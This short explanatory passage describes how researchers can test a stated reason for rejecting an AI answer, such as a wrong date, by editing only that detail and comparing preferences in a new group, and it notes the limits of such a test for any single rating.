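A stated reason or a long look is more useful as a hypothesis that researchers can test by editing the output. If people say they rejected an answer because of a wrong date, researchers can correct only the date and show both versions to a new group. If the new group prefers the corrected answer much more often, the date mattered to people's choices in general. The test can't show that the date decided any one person's rating.
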